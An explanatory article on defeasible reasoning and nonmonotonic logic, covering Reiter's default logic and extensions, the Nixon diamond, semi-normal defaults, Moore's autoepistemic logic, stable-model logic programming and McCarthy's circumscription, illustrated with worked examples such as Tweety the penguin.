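# Defeasible reasoning and default logic

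## Strict rules, rules with exceptions, and incomplete information

Defeasible reasoning is reasoning from generalisations that allow exceptions. It gives good grounds for a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and a person withdraws the conclusion if an exception turns up. Philosophers have discussed such reasoning since Aristotle. Computer scientists have built formal logics for it since the 1970s, because a program that acts in the world has to act before it has all the facts. Default logic, which dates from 1980, is one of these logics.

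In the standard example, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies. Someone who then learns that Tweety is a penguin, and knows that penguins don't fly, withdraws only that conclusion. Tweety is still a bird, "birds fly" is as true as before, and it is still reasonable to conclude that another bird flies if nothing more is known about it.

### What a single exception does

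"All penguins are birds" is a strict generalisation, so one penguin that was not a bird would make it false. "Birds fly" is a defeasible generalisation, or default. It holds even though penguins and ostriches do not fly, and it supports conclusions that a reasoner may later have to withdraw.

In *On Reasoning by Default*, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1978) showed the problem with writing the default as a strict rule. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", the natural translation has three sentences: every bird flies, every penguin is a bird, and no penguin flies. Reiter called the set inconsistent. More exactly, the three sentences imply that there are no penguins, so adding a penguin produces a contradiction. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a program with these sentences and one penguin in its database could prove anything.

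Strict and defeasible generalisations also differ in what happens when a reasoner learns more. Write Γ ⊢ φ for "the conclusion φ follows from the set of premises Γ". A logic is monotonic if, for any further premises Δ,

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ.

In ordinary deductive logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. John McCarthy gave two short arguments for why this must be so in *Circumscription* (1980). First, a proof is a sequence of sentences, each of which is a premise, is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and the sequence is still a proof when more premises are added. Second, if φ is true in every possible situation in which the premises Γ are true, it is also true in every situation in which Γ and Δ are both true, because those are all situations in which Γ is true.

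Suppose someone believes that birds fly, that penguins do not fly, that all penguins are birds, and that Tweety is a bird. By default, it follows that Tweety flies. If they add the premise that Tweety is a penguin, that conclusion no longer follows. A logic is nonmonotonic if adding a premise can remove a conclusion in this way.

People who reason deductively also change their minds, but they can withdraw a conclusion only if they also give up one of its premises. In Tweety's case, the reasoner keeps every premise, learns one more fact, and still withdraws a conclusion.

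The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had already used this point to argue against logic in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974). In a logical system, Minsky complained, "Each added axiom means more theorems, none can disappear", so there is no direct way to tell the system which conclusions not to draw. Minsky took this as a reason to give up on logic as a model of common sense. Reiter admitted that theories with defaults lack a property that all "respectable" logics have, but concluded that they need a properly worked-out logic of their own.

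### Neither "all birds" nor "most birds"

Linguists call sentences like "birds fly" generics. "Birds fly" does not mean that all birds fly, and the evidence from other generics is against reading it as "most birds fly", because no fixed proportion separates true generics from false ones. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) gives the example of "Canadians are right-handed", which is false although most Canadians are right-handed. Conversely, "ducks lay eggs" is true although most ducks do not, since only mature females do. "Ducks are female" sounds wrong, though at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. "Pit bulls attack children" can pass as true because of a small number of dogs, while "squares have four sides" has no exceptions.

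Ordinary conversation supports the same conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, someone who asks how many ravens are black can be told "all", "some" or "most ravens are black", but "ravens are black" is not an acceptable answer, because the generic carries no information about how many. The philosophers Nicholas Asher and Francis Jeffry Pelletier go further. In their example, recounted in the encyclopedia's *Defeasible Reasoning*, "birds fly" may still be true even after a freak accident leaves every surviving bird flightless. Some readers will doubt this, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because the examples of the Canadians and the ducks are enough.

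However, generics and defaults are less closely linked than the literature sometimes suggests. The same encyclopedia entry calls treating a generic as a defeasible rule a promising idea, but a generic can be true without being a good default. "Ducks lay eggs" describes how ducks reproduce, and nobody should conclude from it that a particular duck of unknown sex lays eggs, because more likely than not it doesn't. "Birds fly" is a decent guide to whether Tweety flies, but the truth of the generic alone doesn't explain why. The explanation might still be a statistic, even if "birds fly" does not state one.

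### Why the exceptions cannot go into the rule

Another way to avoid a new logic is to keep the generalisation strict and write the exceptions into it: all birds fly, apart from penguins, ostriches and so on. The list is hard to complete. Minsky used the flying birds in a 1982 address to argue once more that logic could not handle common sense. McCarthy (1982) responded in *A Bird Can Fly*, and began by conceding much of the argument. Writing "not an ostrich" into the rule invites many more qualifications, "including some that no-one has ever heard of before". Dead birds do not fly, and an earlier draft of the paper, from August 1982, adds birds with casts on their wings. An exception that nobody has thought of yet can hardly be part of what everybody knows about birds, and a plan for artificial intelligence that depends on collecting every exception looks hopeless. The exceptions also have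 exceptions. McCarthy remarked that an ostrich might fly if gravity were low enough and the air dense enough.

McCarthy had met the same difficulty in describing actions, and called it the qualification problem. Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to apply, and there is always another to add. *Circumscription* gives a comic example based on the puzzle of ferrying three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a two-seat boat. Someone hears the puzzle and proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. Told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the person replies, "Well, they don't say there isn't a bridge". When bridges are ruled out, the person proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. Told the intended solution, the same person objects that the boat might leak, or that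 a sea monster might swallow it. None of these proposals or objections contradicts the text of the puzzle.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that even laws of nature hold only with a tacit "other things being equal". To use such a law in a deduction, a scientist would have to state every condition that might matter, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many exceptions are cases that nobody has encountered or can even imagine.

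Reiter showed that even a complete list of exceptions would be of little use. The rule would then be that a bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich and not any of the other exceptions. To apply it to Tweety, a reasoner must first prove that Tweety is none of these. A reasoner who knows only that Tweety is a bird cannot prove this, and so cannot conclude anything about whether Tweety flies. This second objection is arguably the more damaging, since it applies even to a list with a single entry.

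A catch-all clause can replace the list of exceptions by stating that a bird can fly unless something prevents it. McCarthy favoured a clause of this form, but saw that with deduction alone it would amount to saying that a bird can fly unless it can't. A deductive reasoner would still have to prove that nothing prevents Tweety from flying. To do without that proof, the reasoner must be allowed to assume that nothing does, as long as the known facts give no sign of an obstacle. No extra axiom can allow this within deductive logic, because the reasoner must withdraw the assumption on learning of an obstacle, and in a monotonic logic new information never removes a conclusion.

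### Not knowing that something is true, and knowing that it is false

Someone who concludes that Tweety flies doesn't know whether Tweety is a penguin. If K is the set of things a reasoner knows, K ⊬ p means that p does not follow from K, while K ⊢ ¬p means that it follows from K that p is false. Deductive logic never allows a reasoner to move from the first to the second, but default reasoning does under certain conditions. Reiter put the general pattern as "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume...", and much of the subject consists of working out what that phrase should mean.

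Concluding that something is false because it is not recorded is sometimes nearly safe. A traveller who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to New York in an Air Canada schedule concludes that there is none. Reiter called this the closed world assumption, under which whatever the record does not support is false. It saves a great deal of writing, because the schedule does not have to list every flight that does not exist, such as, in Reiter's example, a direct one from Vancouver to Moscow. But the assumption is reliable only if the schedule is complete. If the compilers had left out a flight to Chicago because they did not know whether it existed, a reader would still conclude that there was none. In the computer scientist Robert Moore's example, the record is a person's own knowledge, which is very good on the matter in question. People who do not know of having a sister can usually conclude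 that they have none, since they would know if they had one.

Most everyday situations are less well documented than airline routes. Minsky gave the example of crossing a road. A rule against crossing when a car is coming cannot require proof that no car is coming, because such proof is usually unavailable. A pedestrian looks, sees no car and crosses. The pedestrian could always check for more possibilities, such as a car in a blind driveway, a racing car or even a mad scientist's invisible car. How much checking is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how harmful waiting would be, and logic alone determines neither. McCarthy made a related distinction between puzzles and life. In a river-crossing puzzle, convention guarantees that there is no unmentioned bridge, so the assumption works as a rule of inference, whereas at an actual river it is a conjecture.

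Before applying a default on the grounds that there is "no information to the contrary", a reasoner has to check what follows from its knowledge as well as what it has written down. Reiter imagined a travel program that assumes its customers live in Palo Alto unless it can determine otherwise. John Doe's file may list no home town, but if the program also holds that people live where their employer is, and that Doe's employer is in another city, it can deduce that he lives there. When a default does fail, the program may have to revise much more than one belief. If it has planned a whole trip from Palo Alto and then learns that the traveller starts from Los Angeles, it must undo the first leg, and possibly the last, but should leave the rest of the plan alone.

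### Origins in philosophy, law and computing

Aristotle held that scientific understanding proceeds by deduction from truths that have no exceptions, while in practical matters people rely on generalisations that hold only "for the most part". The *Topics* collects many examples of reasoning from such generalisations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later logicians worked almost entirely on deduction, and philosophers returned to the other kind of reasoning piecemeal in the twentieth century, through separate branches of their field.

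In ethics, W. D. Ross wrote about prima facie duties in 1930. A promise gives a person good grounds for thinking they ought to keep it, but an emergency may mean that they ought to do something else. H. L. A. Hart brought the idea to law in a 1949 talk to the Aristotelian Society. An agreement may satisfy the standard definition of a contract, but a further condition, such as fraud, can still "defeat", in Hart's term, the claim that a contract exists. A judge also has to decide based on whatever facts the two parties have chosen to present, so legal procedure requires reasoning from incomplete information.

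Roderick Chisholm made a similar argument about perception in 1957. If something looks red to a person, that person may presume that it is red, until they learn that all the light in the room is red. John Pollock, who developed Chisholm's idea into a general theory, gives the example of a white wall that looks grey in dim light (*Defeasible Reasoning*, 2012). Pollock thought such cases refuted the long-standing view that good reasoning has to be deductively valid.

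Computer scientists took up the subject for practical reasons. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in logic and found that they needed to presume that whatever an action does not affect stays the same. In April 1980, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted a double issue to nonmonotonic reasoning. Its papers, listed in the computer science bibliography dblp under *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 13*, included McCarthy's on circumscription, Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle's on what they called non-monotonic logic, and Reiter's on a logic for default reasoning.

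Those papers and the work that followed contain five main positions on what a default is. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats it as a rule of inference that yields beliefs that later observations may overturn. For McCarthy and many later logicians, "birds fly" is a claim about normal birds, and a reasoner supposes that things are as normal as the known facts permit. Pollock holds that Tweety's being a bird is a reason to believe that Tweety flies, but that other reasons can defeat it. Probabilists read the default as a claim that a thing very probably flies, given that it is a bird. David Israel (1980), in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic*, argues that the search for a special logic rests on confusing what follows from what with what it is reasonable to believe.

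## Defaults as rules of inference

Reiter treated "birds fly" as a rule of inference, which is a way of getting from premises to a conclusion rather than an extra premise. Unlike ordinary rules of inference, such as the one that leads from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q", Reiter's rules depend on what a reasoner has not established as well as on what the reasoner has.

### The parts of a default

A default has the form

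A : B / C

and permits a reasoner who believes A to conclude C, as long as B is consistent with what the reasoner believes. A is the prerequisite and C is the conclusion. B is the consistency condition, which Reiter called the "justification". "Birds fly" becomes

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x).

This rule means that if x is a bird and nothing the reasoner believes rules out that x flies, the reasoner concludes that x flies. The letter x stands for any individual, so the rule is shorthand for a separate default for each individual, including Tweety.

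Here B and C are the same sentence, but they can differ. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, gives a rule that German football organisers might use, which is that a game takes place unless there is snow in the stadium:

football : ¬snow / takesPlace.

The organisers can therefore schedule a game in winter without proving that it will not snow. A default can also have several consistency conditions. It may have no prerequisite, in which case nothing is written before the colon.

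A default theory consists of a set W of facts and a set D of defaults. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, call the facts "hard". The facts give the reasoner an incomplete picture of the world, and the defaults help fill the gaps with plausible conclusions that may be wrong.

### Consistent with what?

The difficult part of the definition is "consistent with what the reasoner believes", because applying a default changes what the reasoner believes. A set of lecture slides, TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017), has an example about a bank with two defaults:

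: creditworthy / approveCredit

: ¬creditworthy / ¬creditworthy

Suppose the bank knows nothing about an applicant. A clerk applies the first default and approves the credit, since nothing shows that the applicant is not creditworthy. The clerk then applies the second, since nothing shows that the applicant is creditworthy either, and so rejects the assumption on which the credit was approved.

To prevent this, the consistency condition has to be checked against the reasoner's final beliefs, not just the beliefs held at the time. But the final beliefs themselves depend on which defaults pass that check. Reiter dealt with this circularity by letting the reasoner guess the final set of beliefs and then check the guess.

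For any set of sentences S (the guess), let Λ(S) be the smallest set U such that

1. U contains every fact in W;
2. U contains everything that follows from U by deductive logic;
3. if A : B / C is one of the defaults, A is in U, and ¬B is not in S, then C is in U.

A set E is an extension of the default theory if E = Λ(E). Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point of Λ.

In the third clause, the prerequisite has to be in U, the set under construction, while the consistency condition only has to be consistent with the guess S. We can therefore check a guess mechanically. First, we cross out every default whose consistency condition contradicts S. We then delete the consistency conditions from the remaining defaults, which turns them into ordinary rules of inference. Finally, we apply those rules and deductive logic to the facts until nothing new follows. If the result is exactly S, then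 S is an extension.

A set can contain the facts, be closed under deduction, and contain the conclusion of every default that applies to it, yet still include beliefs that nothing in the theory supports. These three requirements are therefore not enough to define an extension. Suppose the only fact is that Tweety is a bird, and consider the set of everything that follows from "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety does not fly". This set meets all three requirements, because the default that birds fly does not apply when the set already contains "Tweety does not fly". Nothing in the theory supports that belief, however. Asking for the smallest such set does not help, because no smaller set within this one meets the requirements. Antoniou makes the same point with an Australian who, for no reason, does not drink beer.

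This guess fails Reiter's check. With the default crossed out, the only remaining premise is that Tweety is a bird, and "Tweety does not fly" does not follow from it. Every belief in an extension must be grounded, meaning that the reasoner can derive it from the facts using deduction and the defaults that apply.

Antoniou considers the need to guess one of the most serious obstacles to understanding default logic. But by a theorem of Reiter's, presented in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007), every extension consists of what follows from the facts together with the conclusions of some of the defaults, so with n defaults there are at most 2ⁿ guesses worth checking.

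### One extension, two, or none

In the simplest Tweety theory, the only fact is bird(Tweety) and the only default is bird(Tweety) : flies(Tweety) / flies(Tweety). This gives two candidate extensions to check.

The first guess is that Tweety is a bird, which leaves open whether Tweety flies. This guess doesn't contradict "Tweety flies", so the default stays. The default then yields "Tweety flies", which is not in the guess, so the guess fails. The second guess is that Tweety is a bird and flies. The default stays again, and the result is exactly the guess. This guess is the theory's only extension.

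If we add the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, "Tweety does not fly" follows by deduction. Any guess that contains the facts then fails the consistency condition, so the default does not apply to Tweety. The only extension consists of the facts and what follows from them. The default is still in D and still applies to other birds.

This works because "no penguin flies" is a strict generalisation. If it were a second default, penguin(x) : ¬flies(x) / ¬flies(x), the two defaults would support opposite conclusions and the logic would not favour the penguin default.

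The best-known conflict of this kind is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans are typically not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. (In Reiter and Criscuolo's paper the man is just called John.) The two defaults are

Quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)

Republican(x) : ¬pacifist(x) / ¬pacifist(x)

There are four guesses:

| Guess about Nixon | Defaults that remain | What they yield | Extension? |
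|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Both | Pacifist and not a pacifist | No |
| Pacifist | Quaker default | Pacifist | Yes |
| Not a pacifist | Republican default | Not a pacifist | Yes |
| Pacifist and not a pacifist | Neither | No opinion | No |

The theory has two extensions, and Reiter regarded each as an acceptable set of beliefs. A credulous reasoner accepts what at least one extension contains, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only what all of them contain. The sceptic therefore has no opinion on whether Nixon was a pacifist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), credulous reasoning is most useful in practical decisions, where a person surveys the possible conclusions and chooses between them on other grounds.

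Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, doubt that either extension is rational. The reasoner knows in advance that at least one of the two defaults gives the wrong answer about Nixon, and can do no better than toss a coin to decide which. Both may be wrong, because in their version of the example Quakers are typically doves, Republicans are typically hawks, nobody is both, and some people are neither. Scepticism does not fully answer this objection. One extension makes Nixon a hawk and the other makes him a dove, so a sceptical reasoner still concludes that he is one or the other, when he might be neither.

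Some theories have no extension at all. Take a theory with no facts and the single default

: open / ¬open,

or "if the shop might be open, conclude that it is closed". Suppose the guess does not include that the shop is closed. The default then stays and yields "the shop is closed", so the guess fails. Suppose instead that the guess does include it. The default then drops out, nothing else supports the belief that the shop is closed, and this guess fails too.

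If someone adds this default to the Tweety theory, the combined theory has no extension, so a faulty rule about a shop removes the extension in which Tweety flies. A sceptical reasoner, who accepts any sentence that belongs to every extension, would then have to accept every sentence, because there is no extension that could exclude it.

Antoniou describes two reactions to this. One is that a user who writes nonsense should not expect an answer, just as nobody blames a programming language for a bug in a program. The other is that a reasoning system should tolerate faults, especially if its information comes from several sources that may each be sensible on their own. The second seems more persuasive for Reiter's purpose, since a program with thousands of everyday generalisations is likely to contain some bad combinations.

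### Why normal defaults always work

Reiter called a default normal if its consistency condition is the same as its conclusion, so it has the form A : B / B. The Tweety and Nixon defaults are normal, but the shop default is not. A theory whose defaults are all normal has at least one extension, and a reasoner can build one without guessing.

We list the defaults in any order and start with a set containing the facts and everything that follows from them. At each step, we find the first default on the list whose prerequisite is in the set and whose conclusion is neither in the set nor contradicted by it. We add that conclusion and everything that now follows. We repeat this until no such default is left, or forever if they never run out. The result is the starting set together with everything added to it.

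To see that the result is an extension, suppose first that the facts are consistent. Each step adds only a conclusion that is consistent with the set, so the set stays consistent. Once B is in the set, ¬B can never enter it. Since B is also the consistency condition of the default that produced it, no later step can undermine an earlier one. Every belief in the final set is grounded, because it came from the facts by deduction and by defaults that still apply. Nothing is missing either, because a default that was never used must have a prerequisite that never appeared, a conclusion that was already there, or a conclusion that the set contradicts. The final set therefore passes Reiter's check. (If the facts are inconsistent, the only extension is the set of all sentences.)

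The order of the list determines which extension results. In the Nixon diamond, applying the Quaker default first leads to the conclusion that Nixon is a pacifist, while applying the Republican default first leads to the conclusion that he is not. Every extension of a normal theory results from some order. Adding normal defaults can enlarge an extension or create new ones, but it never eliminates one, so a new rule about shops could not affect the conclusions about Tweety.

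### High-school dropouts and other interactions

Reiter first claimed that all naturally occurring defaults are normal. A year later, Reiter and Criscuolo withdrew the claim, because normal defaults that are reasonable individually can together produce unwarranted conclusions. For example, high-school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed. If both generalisations are expressed as normal defaults, a reasoner who knows only that Bill is a dropout concludes that he is an adult and then that he is employed. But the two generalisations do not support the conclusion that dropouts are typically employed. Reiter and Criscuolo thought a reasoner should have no opinion on whether Bill has a job.

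Their solution was to add a condition to the second default:

adult(x) : employed(x) ∧ ¬dropout(x) / employed(x)

Bill is a dropout, so the facts contradict the consistency condition and the default does not apply to him. It still applies to someone the reasoner knows only to be an adult. As Antoniou points out, "not a dropout" cannot go in the prerequisite instead, because the reasoner would then have to prove it for each adult.

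Reiter and Criscuolo called defaults of this kind semi-normal. In a semi-normal default, the consistency condition includes the conclusion and a further assumption. They used the same device to keep a reasoner neutral about the Quaker Republican. The Quaker default then applies only if it is consistent to assume that the person is not a Republican, and the Republican default only if it is consistent to assume that the person is not a Quaker.

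Reiter and Criscuolo were unhappy with this solution and wanted to keep their theories "as normal as possible". If adults are typically not dropouts, two normal defaults are enough, one to infer that an adult is not a dropout and another to infer that an adult who is not a dropout is employed. But this method is not always available. All 21-year-olds are adults and adults are typically married, yet nobody should conclude that a particular 21-year-old is married. The same method would require the default that adults are typically not 21, which Reiter and Criscuolo thought nobody was likely to include in a description of the world.

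A theory with semi-normal defaults may again have no extension, even if none of its rules is obviously silly. The Dresden slides give three defaults that can be read as follows. Ann comes to the party if she can assume that Bob isn't coming, Bob comes if he can assume that Carol isn't, and Carol comes if she can assume that Ann isn't. If only Ann comes, Bob can assume that Carol isn't coming, so he comes too, and this removes the reason for expecting Ann. Every other combination fails in a similar way.

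In practice, anyone who adds a default has to check how it interacts with the existing ones. Reiter and Criscuolo proposed a program that would look for possible conflicts and have the designer decide what to conclude in each case. This partly brings back the list of exceptions that defaults were supposed to make unnecessary, since someone has to write "not a dropout" into the rule about adults. But a reasoner no longer has to prove that each exception is absent. Default logic therefore avoids Reiter's objection to a complete list of exceptions, but it only partly avoids McCarthy's objection that nobody can complete the list.

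### Lukaszewicz's repair

In 1988, Lukaszewicz changed the definition of an extension so that every default theory has at least one. In his version, the reasoner records the consistency conditions of all the defaults it has applied. It may apply a new default only if the default's conclusion leaves all of those conditions, and the default's own, consistent with the reasoner's beliefs.

Antoniou's example has two facts, that it is Sunday and that it is a holiday, and two defaults:

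Sunday : goFishing ∧ ¬wakeUpLate / goFishing

holiday : wakeUpLate / wakeUpLate

In Reiter's logic, the only extension is the one in which the person wakes up late. A reasoner who guesses that the person goes fishing must still apply the holiday default, and its conclusion contradicts the assumption behind that guess. In Lukaszewicz's logic, a reasoner who has concluded that the person goes fishing may not apply the holiday default, so there is a second extension in which the person goes fishing. His logic also never applies the self-defeating default about the shop, because its conclusion contradicts its own consistency condition, so the reasoner is left with just the facts.

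This change keeps all of Reiter's extensions, and adding defaults no longer destroys extensions. However, a default can now block others that would undermine it, just because it was applied first. In the bank example, Reiter's logic has a single extension, in which the applicant is not creditworthy and the bank has not approved any credit. Lukaszewicz's version adds another, in which the clerk approves the credit and then has to ignore the rule about creditworthiness because applying it would undermine the approval. It is hard to see why a bank would want that extension, so the change is not purely an improvement.

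Neither version requires the consistency conditions to be consistent with each other. In an example that Antoniou takes from David Poole, a robot knows that one of its two arms is broken but not which one. By default, an arm is usable if it is consistent to assume that it is usable and not broken. The robot cannot show that the left arm is broken, nor that the right arm is, so it concludes that both are usable. Later variants of default logic avoid this by testing all the conditions together. But sometimes separate testing gives the right result. A traveller is right to pack a sweater because the weather may be bad and a swimsuit because it may be good, even though the two assumptions cannot both be true.

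### Reasoning from one's own ignorance

Robert Moore thought that some of the early work on nonmonotonic logic had confused two kinds of reasoning. One is guessing from inconclusive evidence, as when someone concludes that Tweety, a bird, can fly. In the other, a person concludes that they have no older brother because they would know of one if they had one, and they know of none.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true, so this is not a guess. The reasoning is still nonmonotonic, because if the person discovers an older brother, the premise "I do not know of one" stops being true and the conclusion no longer follows. Moore called this kind of reasoning autoepistemic because its premises are about the reasoner's own beliefs.

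His autoepistemic logic adds a symbol K, where Kp means that the reasoner believes p. If b stands for "I have an older brother", the first premise is b → Kb. Given a set of premises T, Moore defined a possible set of beliefs E for an ideal reasoner by the equation

E = Cn(T ∪ {Kp : p is in E} ∪ {¬Kp : p is not in E}),

where Cn(X) is everything that follows from X by deductive logic. In other words, the reasoner believes exactly what follows from the premises together with a complete and accurate account of what it believes and does not believe. Moore called such a set a stable expansion.

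As in Reiter's logic, the definition is circular, so we use it by guessing and checking. Suppose b → Kb is the only premise, and guess that the reasoner does not believe b. Then ¬Kb is available, and with the premise it yields ¬b, so the reasoner believes that there is no older brother, which agrees with the guess. If we instead guess that the reasoner believes b, then Kb is available, but b does not follow from Kb and the premise, so the guess fails.

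A default can be translated into this language. Brewka and colleagues give a formula of the following kind for a default like the one about Tweety:

K bird(Tweety) ∧ ¬K¬flies(Tweety) → flies(Tweety)

The default that birds fly translates into Moore's logic as "If the reasoner believes that Tweety is a bird, and does not believe that Tweety does not fly, then Tweety flies." The translation gives the right answer in simple cases, but the two logics differ in what can support a belief. Given the premise Kp → p (if the reasoner believes p, then p is true), Moore's logic allows the reasoner to believe p only because the reasoner believes p. The corresponding default in Reiter's logic has p as both prerequisite and conclusion. It never adds a belief, because the reasoner would first have to derive p from the facts. Denecker and colleagues conclude that Reiter's logic captures Moore's idea better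 than Moore's own logic does.

They also use the comparison against Reiter. Suppose that Tweety is a penguin, and that the reasoner believes Tweety is a bird but does not know it is a penguin and has no belief that it does not fly. The formula is then false, because Tweety does not fly. A general version covering every bird is false if there is even one flightless bird that the reasoner has not recognised as flightless, but "Birds fly" can still be true. In their view, Reiter built an excellent logic, but for a strict generalisation about the reasoner's own knowledge, which he had substituted for the defeasible one.

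### From databases to logic programs

The closed-world assumption, under which whatever a record does not support is false, also fits into default logic. For each simple statement a, such as "there is a direct flight from Vancouver to Moscow", add the normal default

: ¬a / ¬a.

For a database that only lists simple facts, this gives the same result as adding the negation of every statement that does not follow from the database. For other databases, defaults do better. Suppose an airline's database shows that a passenger flew on Monday or Tuesday, but not which. Neither "Monday" nor "Tuesday" follows, so adding the negation of both contradicts the database. The defaults instead produce two extensions, one in which the passenger flew only on Monday and one in which the passenger flew only on Tuesday.

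Programmers were already using a similar idea. In the programming language Prolog, a condition "not p" succeeds if the attempt to prove p fails. This is called negation as failure, and for years it lacked a generally accepted definition of what programs that used it meant. One solution was to treat "not p" as the consistency condition of a default. The default

bird(x) : ¬penguin(x) / flies(x)

becomes the program rule

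flies(X) ← bird(X), not penguin(X).

The conclusion goes to the left of the arrow, the prerequisite goes to the right, and the consistency condition ¬penguin(x) becomes "not penguin(X)".

*The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) gives a definition that works just like Reiter's check. It starts with a guessed set M of simple statements. It deletes every rule with a condition "not p" where p is in M, and then deletes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. This leaves a program without negation, from which a fixed set of statements follows. If that set is exactly M, then M is a stable model.

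If a program contains only the rule above and the fact bird(Tweety), one possible guess is that Tweety is a bird and flies. The guess doesn't include "Tweety is a penguin", so the "not" condition is dropped from the rule. The fact and the remaining rule together yield exactly what was guessed, so the guess is a stable model. Adding the fact penguin(Tweety) removes the whole rule, and "Tweety flies" no longer follows.

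The other two patterns reappear as well. The rules p ← not q and q ← not p have two stable models, one containing p and one containing q, and the single rule p ← not p has none. Gelfond and Lifschitz also show that negation as failure is useful for more than exceptions. In a two-player game, a position is winning if there is a move from it to a position that is not winning for the opponent:

winning(X) ← move(X, Y), not winning(Y)

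If the only move is from position 1 to position 2, position 1 is winning in the only stable model. If there is also a move from 2 to 1, there are two stable models: position 1 is winning in one, and position 2 in the other.

For Gelfond and Lifschitz, a program had a definite meaning only if it had exactly one stable model. Later researchers used programs with several stable models, treating each as one solution to a search problem, and this became the basis of answer set programming. In *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*, Lifschitz credits several people with reaching the definition of a stable model independently, including the philosopher Kit Fine and the computer scientists Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux. This independent discovery suggests that Reiter's way of handling the circle was more than a technical trick, though it does not make it the right account of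 "birds fly".

### Why a rule and not a statement?

On this view, a default permits a step in reasoning, and a permission is neither true nor false, so nobody has to work out what proportion of birds must fly for "birds fly" to be true. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, the conclusion that Tweety flies was false, but the reasoner who drew it from the available information applied the rule correctly and has no reason to give up the rule. This is also the natural reply to Denecker and colleagues, because an unnoticed penguin makes their general statement about the reasoner's knowledge false but cannot do the same to a rule.

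The presumption of innocence is perhaps the best example for this view. Antoniou writes it as

accused(x) : innocent(x) / innocent(x).

A court should presume a defendant innocent even if most of the defendants who come before it are guilty. The rule is meant to prevent wrongful convictions, not to describe the normal defendant or report a high probability. Conversely, a majority is not always enough to justify a default. In 1980, Reiter and Criscuolo remarked that even if most voters preferred Carter, one would not want to assume that a particular voter, Maureen, did. They thought that "Birds fly", by contrast, describes the typical bird as well as the majority of birds.

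The view is also exact. "In the absence of information to the contrary" is vague in ordinary speech, but once someone has written down the facts and the defaults, whether a given set of beliefs is an extension, and so whether a given step is allowed, is a mathematical question. For the robot with the broken arm, the definition gives a clear but wrong answer, and it is precise enough for us to see where the mistake comes from.

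This exactness covers only the use of rules that someone has already chosen. Default logic works just as well with "birds are green" as with "birds fly", and it does not explain why one is the better rule. Reiter and Criscuolo's remark about typical birds suggests that the explanation has something to do with what birds are like, but a default is neither true nor false, so it does not state what they are like. A reasoner also cannot derive new defaults from old ones within the logic, because its conclusions are sentences and defaults are not. For instance, one default about Swedes and another about Japanese people yield no conclusion about a person known only to be one or the other, although Neufeld and Horton (2013), in *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge*, count it in Reiter's favour that his logic can treat such cases differently.

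## Defaults as claims about normal cases

McCarthy reads "birds fly" as the claim that normal birds fly. This claim can be true or false, and penguins do not make it false because they are not normal in this respect. To conclude that Tweety flies, a reasoner must also assume that Tweety is a normal bird. McCarthy's logic, circumscription, makes that assumption precise.

### Keeping abnormality to a minimum

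Circumscription writes the default as an ordinary strict sentence containing a predicate *ab*, for "abnormal":

bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x).

Deduction alone gets nothing about Tweety from this, since nobody can prove that Tweety is not abnormal. Circumscription adds the assumption that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. Let T(ab) stand for everything the reasoner accepts, and let Q < ab mean that every Q is abnormal but some abnormal things are not Q. In its simplest form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the circumscription of *ab* is

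T(ab) ∧ ¬∃Q [T(Q) ∧ Q < ab].

In words, the facts hold, and no smaller class could take the place of the abnormal things without contradicting them.

Suppose the reasoner knows only the default and that Tweety is a bird. Tweety may be normal and fly, may be abnormal and not fly, or may be abnormal and fly anyway. The simple formula rules out the third possibility but not the second. It keeps the class of flying things fixed while it shrinks the class of abnormal ones, and if Tweety does not fly, Tweety has to be abnormal. The formula therefore has to let the class of flying things vary as well:

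T(ab, flies) ∧ ¬∃Q∃F [T(Q, F) ∧ Q < ab].

The first possibility is now preferred to both of the others, so the reasoner concludes that nothing is abnormal and that Tweety flies. If the reasoner learns that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, only the second possibility is left. Tweety is then abnormal, and every other bird still counts as normal.

Circumscription is hard to compute. Its formula quantifies over all classes Q, which makes it second-order, and no mechanical procedure can list everything that follows in second-order logic. Circumscription also handles conflicts between defaults poorly. If "penguins do not fly" is itself a default, it needs its own abnormality predicate. A penguin must then be abnormal in one respect or the other, and the formula does not determine which, so the reasoner draws no conclusion about whether penguins fly. A designer can give one predicate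 priority, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such priorities are ad hoc because they come from outside the logic.

### The most normal situations

In 1987 the computer scientist Yoav Shoham generalised McCarthy's idea. His models, which logicians call preferential models, consist of possible situations and an ordering of them, in which s ≺ t means that s is more normal than t. The conditional α ⇒ β, read as "if α, normally β", holds in a model if β is true in all the most normal situations in which α is true. Circumscription is the special case in which one situation is more normal than another if its abnormal things are a proper subset of the other's.

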